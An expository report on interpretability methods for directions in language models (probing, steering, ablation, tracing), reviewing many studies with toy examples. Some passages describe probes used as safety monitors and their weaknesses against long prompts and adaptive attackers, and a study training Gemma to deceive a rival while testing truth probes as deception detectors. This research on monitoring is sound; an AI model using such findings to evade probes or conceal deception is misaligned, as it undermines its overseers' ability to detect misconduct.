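# Detection, steering, ablation and tracing: what each test shows about a direction inside a language model

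## Directions inside a language model and four questions about them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what those numbers do. One of the field's most common findings is a direction, which is a way the activations can vary that correlates with some concept, such as the truth of a statement or whether the model can answer questions about a named person.

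Once researchers have a direction, they can measure it, push the activations along it, remove it, or trace its effects through the rest of the network. They can easily do one of these and then write as if they had done the others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, points out that studies that trained classifiers on activations seldom checked their claims by intervening on the model.

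### Activations, layers and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much interpretability work follows the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In this report, h stands for the residual-stream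 vector at one layer and one token position, which is what researchers usually mean by "the activation" there.

Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. An edit to the vector at layer 15 is therefore available to every later layer and can reach the output by many routes at once.

At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Researchers often measure behaviour as the gap between two logits, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For instance, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave the small model GPT-2 sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something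 to somebody. The logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by about 3.5 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 33 times as likely (e^3.5 ≈ 33).

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space as h. The projection of h on v is the dot product v·h, a single number found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. When v corresponds to a concept, that number is the feature's value at that token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these values to sliders, one along each direction, that move to new positions with every new input.

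A direction need not match any single entry of the vector. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual entries have no special significance there. This makes directions harder to find, because a researcher can check single entries one by one but needs a separate tool to find a direction that combines several.

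The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false, because GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and several other models represent numbers on a spiral. These results don't contradict the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that almost no result could, since its defenders can treat each failure as an exception. They prefer claims about one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset.

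An example from their survey shows that a classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of concept. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Accuracy was only 62–75% when the labels were "black stone" and "white stone", but reached 99% when they were "my stone" and "your stone".

Even when a concept lies along a direction, "its direction" can mean either the vector that the concept adds to an activation or the vector that reads its value back out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum, h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + …, where each z is a feature's value and each a is the vector that the feature adds. Reading out the value of feature i requires a vector b_i for which b_i·h ≈ z_i, and b_i can differ from a_i. Suppose that "cat"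 adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). A text with cat-value c and happy-value p then has the activation (c + p, p). The vector (1, −1) recovers c exactly, while (1, 0) returns c + p. To exclude the other features, the reading vector must be perpendicular to the vectors they add. Garg and colleagues prove that if only a few features are active at a time, a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions and still allow a linear readout of each, an arrangement called superposition.

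Two ways of obtaining directions recur throughout this literature. The simpler one, the difference in means, starts from labelled examples. Average the activations on inputs that have the concept, average them on inputs that lack it, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

d = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent),  v = d / |d|

*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for experiments of this kind, uses it to reproduce a well-known "truth direction" in a LLaMA-2 model. The program runs true and false statements through the model, records the layer-14 activation at the last token of each, and takes the true mean minus the false mean. (In that experiment it keeps the raw difference and skips the scaling.)

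A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its encoder computes a value f_j(h) for every feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as roughly the sum of f_j(h)·d_j. Each learned feature is called an SAE latent, and d_j is its decoder direction. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each latent has its own learned threshold, and values below it become zero while values above it pass through unchanged. Researchers typically name a latent based on the texts that activate it. The encoder computes the latent's value, but the vector to add comes from the decoder, so reading and adding differ here too. The training objective covers reconstruction and sparsity but not whether a latent affects what the larger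 model does, which is consistent with Mueller and colleagues' judgment that SAEs are correlational.

### The four questions

Given a direction v at some layer, and a measure of behaviour L such as a logit gap, one can ask:

1. Is the concept readable here? Detection predicts the concept from the activation. In the simplest case the rule is to guess "present" when v·h > t, for some threshold t.
2. Does pushing here change behaviour? Steering adds a multiple of the direction during a run, h′ = h + αv, and measures L(h′) − L(h).
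3. Does behaviour depend on what is here? Ablation removes the component along v, h′ = h − (v·h)v, or fixes it at a constant c, h′ = h + (c − v·h)v, and measures the same difference in L.
4. By what route does it reach the output? Tracing takes a change from h to h′, records what some later component C computes as a result, and then runs the original input again with only C altered: L(C set to C(h′)) − L(h).

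The quantity in the last item is a kind of indirect effect, a term Mueller and colleagues take from the statistics of causal mediation. An indirect effect is the difference in an output when one intermediate variable takes another value.

Other papers use different categories. *Representation Engineering* (2023) lists correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery, where recovery means deleting a concept completely, then restoring the candidate activity to see how much performance returns. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish association, control, sufficiency and use. Their association and control correspond closely to detection and steering. Sufficiency means that the feature's natural value reproduces the behaviour, and use means that the model's own computation depends on the feature. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent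 the correctness of their answers, says its three causal methods "answer different questions". Lee and colleagues distinguish only two claims, that a feature can be decoded from an activation and that later computation uses it.

Under all of these schemes, decoding a concept does not count as proof that it matters downstream. The schemes differ only in how finely they divide the causal side. The route is a separate question because steering and ablation show how an edit changes the output but not what happens in between. Two edits with the same effect on L may work through entirely different components.

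### A model with three coordinates

The four operations can disagree even in a model small enough to compute by hand. Let a concept y be either 0 or 1. The activation has three entries, with h1 = y, h2 = y and h3 = 0 on every input. The output is

L = 2·h2 + 2·h3

When y = 0, the activation is (0, 0, 0) and L = 0. When y = 1, the activation is (1, 1, 0) and L = 2. Each coordinate axis is a direction, and the activation's projection onto it is the corresponding entry. This set-up is a variation on a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built for a related purpose.

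The h1 axis detects y perfectly, since h1 equals y. Adding 5 to h1 or setting it to zero doesn't change L, because h1 does not appear in the formula for L. The h2 axis detects y equally well. Adding 1 to h2 raises L by 2, and setting h2 to zero when y = 1 lowers L from 2 to 0. The h3 axis can't detect y, because h3 is 0 whatever y is. Setting h3 to zero therefore changes nothing, but adding 1 to it raises L by 2, as much as adding 1 to h2 does.

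| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at y = 0 and at y = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Detection: does the value reveal y? | always | always | never |
| Steering: change in L after adding 1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Ablation at y = 1: change in L | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tracing: route from y to L | stops at h1 | y → h2 → L | y never reaches h3 |
| Sensitivity: weight in L | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution to L when y goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

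Most of the trouble comes from confusing the last two rows, sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how much L would change per unit change in a coordinate, and for the three axes it is (0, 2, 2). Contribution is how much of the change in L comes through a coordinate when the input changes, and it equals the coordinate's weight times the amount the coordinate moves. As y goes from 0 to 1, the coordinates move by (1, 1, 0), so the contributions are 0·1 = 0, 2·1 = 2 and 2·0 = 0. They add up to 2, which is the whole change in L. Steering measures sensitivity, but explaining why L is higher when y = 1 requires contribution. On the h3 axis, sensitivity is 2 and contribution is 0.

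Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 causally disconnected, because no value of it changes the output. They call a direction like h3 dormant, because it has almost no effect at the values it takes on real data but could have a large effect at other values. They also warn that in a toy network, including the one here, these labels depend on treating the given coordinates as the natural units, and that rotating the hidden layer can change which directions are disconnected or dormant.

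A difference in means also doesn't fit under a single label. In the three-coordinate model it is (1, 1, 0), or (0.71, 0.71, 0) after scaling to length 1. This direction detects y perfectly. Adding one unit of it raises L by about 1.41, and removing it when y = 1 takes L to 0. On these results it looks as good as h2, although half of it is the inert h1. A positive result shows that the direction as a whole has an effect, but not which part of it is responsible.

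In a real network, the weights on h change from one input to the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure these weights, or sensitivities, with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found that sensitivity concentrates in few directions at a time. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Directions like h1, which have a clear reading and hardly any effect, are therefore common.

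### What it means for a model to use a direction

"The model uses this direction" means that when the model processes unedited text, the value along the direction varies with the concept and this variation affects the output. In the three-coordinate model, the claim is true of h2 but false of h3, however strongly steering works, because the natural range of h3 (the values it takes on unedited inputs) contains only 0. Adding 1 to h3 does show how the model behaves in that state, but the model never enters it unaided. Large pushes are common in practice. In the published experiments that Che and Li re-examined, on latents that separate known from unknown entities, the added vector was roughly twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

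Ablation picks out h2 correctly in this model, but it cannot replace the other tests. If the output were L = 2·max(h1, h2), both coordinates would feed it, but removing either one alone when y = 1 would leave L at 2, because the other supplies the same value. Che and Li make the general point that removing one component can leave behaviour intact when several carry the same information. Ablation can also give a false positive. In the original model, removing a direction that mixes h1 with h3 changes the output, even though that direction is not on the route from y to L. Tracing would show the route, but detection is needed to establish that the route carries y rather than something that happened to vary with y in the test inputs.

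Mueller and colleagues give an example of why the answer matters. When a model refuses a request, the refusal might depend on a representation of toxicity or of something that accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If the two nearly always occur together in a dataset, a classifier will be able to detect both. But the model would refuse a harmless question that mentions the group only if its refusals depend on the mention rather than on toxicity.

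## Detection: what a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the grammatical and semantic properties they could extract from each layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that work and identifies its main weakness: researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, so a good score can't show that the model uses the information.

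### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect statements with known labels, y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, and run each one through the model. Then they choose the layer and token whose activations they will read. Many studies fit a separate probe at every layer, because a concept can be readable at one layer but not another. The last token in the prompt is a common choice, because the model computes the start of its answer there. Other studies average the activations over all tokens.

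This leaves one vector h per statement. A linear probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

s = w·h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)], a loss that grows large when p is close to the wrong label. The probe's direction is w scaled to length 1. It usually differs from the difference-in-means direction, and the best direction for detection is often not the best for steering.

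A probe's score on its training examples means little. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some weight vector w will separate almost any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on held-out examples, often with AUROC. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards, not that the information is missing.

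A random split does not always give a fair test. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, probe for relations between shapes in technical drawings. They put all the pairs from one drawing in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe is never tested on a drawing used to train it.

### What a good score establishes

A high held-out AUROC shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries at that layer and token can predict the concept, or something that varies with it in the test data. A low score shows less, because a different kind of probe, more data or another layer might succeed.

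Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success would then show only that the input contained the information needed for the task. A linear probe can compute much less on its own, so its success is better evidence that the model has already put the information into an accessible form.

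A probe used for monitoring only needs to predict accurately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. The best probes roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to act as classifiers, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the team passed the uncertain cases (about 8% of prompts) to a language model, the error fell further, though with wide error bars. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. These probes can work even if Gemini itself doesn't use the direction they read. A feature that merely accompanies attacks is as good a signal as the attack itself, provided it still accompanies them after deployment.

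That condition often fails. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over many tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring token or window instead of an average helped, but their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Performance can also drop between similar datasets. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe fitted on one set of mathematics problems (MATH) reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another (GSM8K), even with the same model. Re-expressing the activations relative to a set of anchor examples raised this to 0.75.

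Testing a probe on new data also helps check claims about mechanism. If a "truth" probe fails on a new set of true and false statements, it was probably detecting something specific to the old set. Success makes the "truth" label more believable but doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

### Confounded labels

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that a perfect score can mislead. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so "deductive" and "from the LogiQA benchmark" were the same label. The abductive questions also had two answer options, while the others had four. The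 probe remained nearly perfect on the four-option questions alone, a result Sahoo and colleagues attribute to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter.

They then used regression to subtract from each activation whatever the question's source, number of options and response length could predict. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the original separation. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the method itself causes part of the drop. Each question's source is also its label here, so subtracting what the source predicts removes the average difference between the three groups, which a linear probe relies on. A real representation of deduction would have disappeared in the same way. The result does show that the original probe's 100% score is not evidence for separate reasoning types.

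Another of their results is mild evidence for the opposite conclusion. When they matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three types, 42.5% of the traces matched the intended type, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With several hundred traces, that difference is about five standard errors, although they interpret the result as a largely uniform strategy.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using matched inputs, which differ in the concept but not in anything else a probe could use. For reasoning types, the deductive and abductive questions would have the same length, subjects and template. If the confound coincides with the label in every example, no later statistical correction can replace matched inputs.

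### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may also fit its training labels without much help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to address this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

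| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but could memorise nearly everything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

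*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the representation makes word identity easy to read, a probe can also easily learn a random label for each word. Low selectivity is then partly due to the representation.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words better than properties of whole sentences. Later researchers have adapted them to test for shortcuts that their own probes might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a given state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching with earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this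 control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A plain shuffle of the labels rules out much less. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes fitted to the true labels were at least 99.97% accurate at detecting whether a count was odd or even, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. This rules out memorisation but not confounding, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the concept. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a permutation test of this kind with p < 0.0002.

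### Information that later layers never read

Even with clean labels, a selective probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's behaviour, like the h1 coordinate in the three-coordinate model. Belinkov's review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy deliberately created this situation. They built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so tracking the property couldn't help a model with its task. Probes could still predict the property from the trained model's activations.

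Improving the probe cannot show whether the model uses the property, because that depends on the layers after the probe. Early attempts to test this by intervening gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations using a probe for grammatical number, and its predictions improved on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read and found that removing one with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much. Belinkov advised using controls and baselines suited to the question, and intervening if the question is about use.

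### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied that advice to individual features. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and recorded the layer 20 activation on the last token of the prompt. A truth probe from earlier work separated true statements from false ones in these activations with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used an SAE from Gemma Scope to split the activations into 16,384 latents. If f_i is the value of latent i and d_i is its decoder direction, the probe's score is roughly the sum of f_i·(w·d_i) plus a constant.

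They ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d_i|, which is how much the probe's score changes per unit of the latent. The second used the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False), the corresponding measure for the model's answer. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers formed a shared set of latents that ranked high on both lists, a probe-only set that ranked high only on the first, and a random set. They subtracted each set's contribution from the activation and let the model continue.

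Removing 16 shared latents flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only sets of equal size flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe's score changed more when the probe-only set was removed, with a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared set. The model gave well-formed answers throughout.

Tiwari and colleagues write at one point that probe-only latents alter the probe's reading without changing behaviour, but their data suggest that these latents do change behaviour, though less than shared latents do. Ablating probe-only latents flipped 6% of answers, six times the random rate. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between probe-only and shared latents narrowed, with flip rates of 8.5% and 12.2%. The flip rate also misses any ablation that weakens an answer without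 reversing it.

Their comparison of further sets, each with 16 latents, changes the picture again:

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The learned mask picks the latents that contribute most to the probe's score on real inputs, based on both their activity and their alignment with w. These latents moved both the probe and the model more than any other set. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so this direction does affect behaviour. The ranking by |w·d_i| failed. It measures the probe's sensitivity to a latent and ignores whether the latent is ever active, so the distinction between sensitivity and contribution applies to the probe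 as well as the model. The low score of the largest-gradient set fits this explanation. It is also evidence against the idea that the shared latents did better only because the researchers had selected them for their gradients. These results come from one layer of one model, with one SAE and one main task.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines truth probes as detectors of deception. Researchers usually fit such a probe on contexts where the model answers honestly, then apply it where the model may be lying. If the probe scores below chance there, they might conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

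In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always equal, so fitting a probe to either label yields the same probe, and these trials can't show which of the two it detects. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. If the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it ranks that pair incorrectly for the other, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1.

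Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The score of 0.006 doesn't necessarily follow from the label argument. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those trials.

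One clear counterexample is enough to show that a below-chance score does not by itself mean truth information is gone. Stronger conclusions need more evidence. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the other had about 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. More seriously, the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived reliably. Fitting the mixed probe also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying won't have.

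Refitting a probe for every condition adds another source of error. Jayabahu gave one unmodified Llama-3.1-8B model 14 system prompts. A single probe, fitted on a separate reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on those trials, a spread that could be mistaken for a large change inside the model. On the prompt with the widest gap between the two methods, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. Testing on more data of the same kind as the training data would not have exposed the difference.

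### Readable relations and wrong answers

Liang and colleagues looked for information that a probe can read but a model fails to express. They wrote out technical drawings as text, listing only shapes and coordinates, and asked which of eight answers, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint, described the relation between two shapes. They trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the model's activations, and also asked the model to choose among the same eight answers without giving it any examples. They scored both with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over the classes. Uniform guessing scores about 0.125.

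Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. The controls on the probes are thorough. Shuffling the labels lowered the probes' scores by 0.56 to 0.60. Probes on untrained networks of the same design reached only 0.475 to 0.546, while a nonlinear classifier working from the raw coordinates reached about 0.70. These two results show that the information about the relations was already in the input and that training made it more accessible to a linear probe.

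A second task was to tell whether a whole drawing had too few constraints, too many or just enough. Probes on untrained networks scored 0.676 to 0.690, close to the 0.718 to 0.739 for probes on trained models, so the trained models' scores are misleading without that comparison.

The comparison between probe and answer is uneven, since the probe had thousands of labelled examples and the model had none, so the gap between them cannot settle whether the models use the relations. Some of the gap comes from the answer format. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time, and correcting for such preferences raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs closed much more of the gap, raising three models from between 0.089 and 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699, slightly above probes fitted on the same pairs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this training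 could have created new features instead of connecting existing ones to the output. Their evidence strongly supports the narrow claim that a probe can read information that does not appear in a model's answers to this question before fine-tuning.

It is much weaker evidence that the information can't control those answers. The steering test covered only one change of class in each task, using a difference-in-means direction. For the relations, the largest push produced the intended answer in at most 7% of cases, no better than random directions. Another direction or another pair of classes might have worked. Liang and colleagues also corrupted the input for one shape and then restored its clean activation at a later layer. This often repaired the probe's prediction, but they measured only that prediction, so the experiment did not test whether the restored information reached the model's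 answer.

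## Steering: what adding a direction shows

Unlike a probe, steering changes the model's run. The remaining layers continue from the edited vector:

h′ = h + αv

Apart from random variation in sampling, any difference between steered and unsteered outputs comes from the added direction. It is much harder to work out what that difference implies about unsteered runs.

### The operation and its settings

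Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from just two prompts. To make GPT-2-XL more affectionate, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model continued a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

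The difference between two prompts' activations includes everything that distinguishes the prompts, not just the intended concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other with the opposite letter. They took the activations at the answer letter and added the averaged difference at every token after the user's prompt.

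The experimenter must choose the source of v, the layer, the token positions and the strength α. The choice of layer can greatly change the effect. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects around layer 13 for all seven behaviours. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

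A given α means little by itself, because activations are longer in some layers and models than in others. The ratio |αv| / |h| is more informative because it gives the size of the push relative to the activation's length. Researchers can also scale the push by the values the feature takes on real text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each steering factor by the feature's largest value on a set of examples.

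The ratio also matters because each block of a transformer rescales the residual-stream vector before reading it. For example, adding 10 along the first axis to the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (13, 4), which has length 13.6. After rescaling to length 1, the second entry is 0.29 instead of 0.80, even though the edit changed only the first. A large push therefore weakens everything else the next block reads.

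### Sensitivity outside the natural range

A positive result shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to this edit, at this layer and strength, on the prompts tested. Turner and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, writing that the success of their method was evidence "that models *use* feature-related information", though they limited the causal claim to the contexts they had examined. Their experiments show that later layers respond to the added vector, but not that differences along this vector explain what the model writes without the edit.

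A small change to the three-coordinate model shows how far apart these claims can be. Suppose that h1 and h2 still equal y, but the output is now

L = 2·h2 + 4·max(0, h1 − 3)

On real inputs h1 is 0 or 1, so the second term is always zero. Adding 5 to h1 when y = 0 activates this term and raises L by 4·(5 − 3) = 8, four times the natural difference between y = 0 and y = 1. The h1 direction now detects the concept perfectly and steers the output strongly, but the model still doesn't use it on real inputs.

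Adding a direction with a large coefficient can also damage the model in a way that looks like success. Turner and colleagues list a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 among their failures. The steered text mentions weddings repeatedly, but in broken sentences such as "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore". A count of wedding-related words would still score it highly. Damage is easier to mistake for success when the target behaviour is itself a kind of failure, such as giving wrong answers or claiming not to know, because a damaged model may do the same.

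### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt can put a model in the same state as steering does. Their proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and an ordinary activation from another as a function of the model's weights. Under their assumptions this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They constructed weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the function can't be zero everywhere. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability of a match with any of them is also zero. Earlier work had shown that training preserves the property they needed.

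The theorem is less informative than it sounds because it concerns only exact equality. It applies equally to a push of one millionth of the activation's length, which would hardly change anything. Interpretation depends on how far the steered state is from ordinary ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

The experiments cover three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The set-up nearly guarantees this failure, because the steered activation at that position is the ordinary one plus αv, and another token would match only if its activation differed from the original token's by exactly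 αv. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered answer.

The team also tried prompts that began with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or more examples, one model's answers resembled the steered ones, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they had been without examples. The greater distance is only weak evidence of a different mechanism, because a long prefix changes an activation in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. The experiment does show that similar behaviour can arise from different internal states. It also counts against the team's broader claim that no real prompt produces the steered *behaviour*, a claim the theorem doesn't support either.

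### Steering at the size of a natural change

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured the distance directly. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The test was whether steering could restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt.

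Their steering vector was a function vector, which averages the outputs of a few attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) over prompts that demonstrate the task correctly. They chose a task, layer and strength at which steering worked well, then tested 64 new prompts per model. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative by 4.41 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.64 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the effects of other edits as fractions of those gains.

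| Edit to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, at one block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
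| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural change" at a block is the difference between its activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the size of the natural change, it had almost no effect. The correct prompt's own activation also had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have at that point.

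The conclusion holds for the blocks the team tested, but the choice of block favours it. The heads that supplied each function vector are in later blocks than the one where the team added it. On the correct prompt, the activation at the tested block doesn't yet include those heads' output, so it is unsurprising that it can't restore the task. A comparison at a block after those heads would be a fairer test of whether the vector resembles something the model computes. The team also replaced only the last token's activation, and acknowledges that information about the task may be at other positions.

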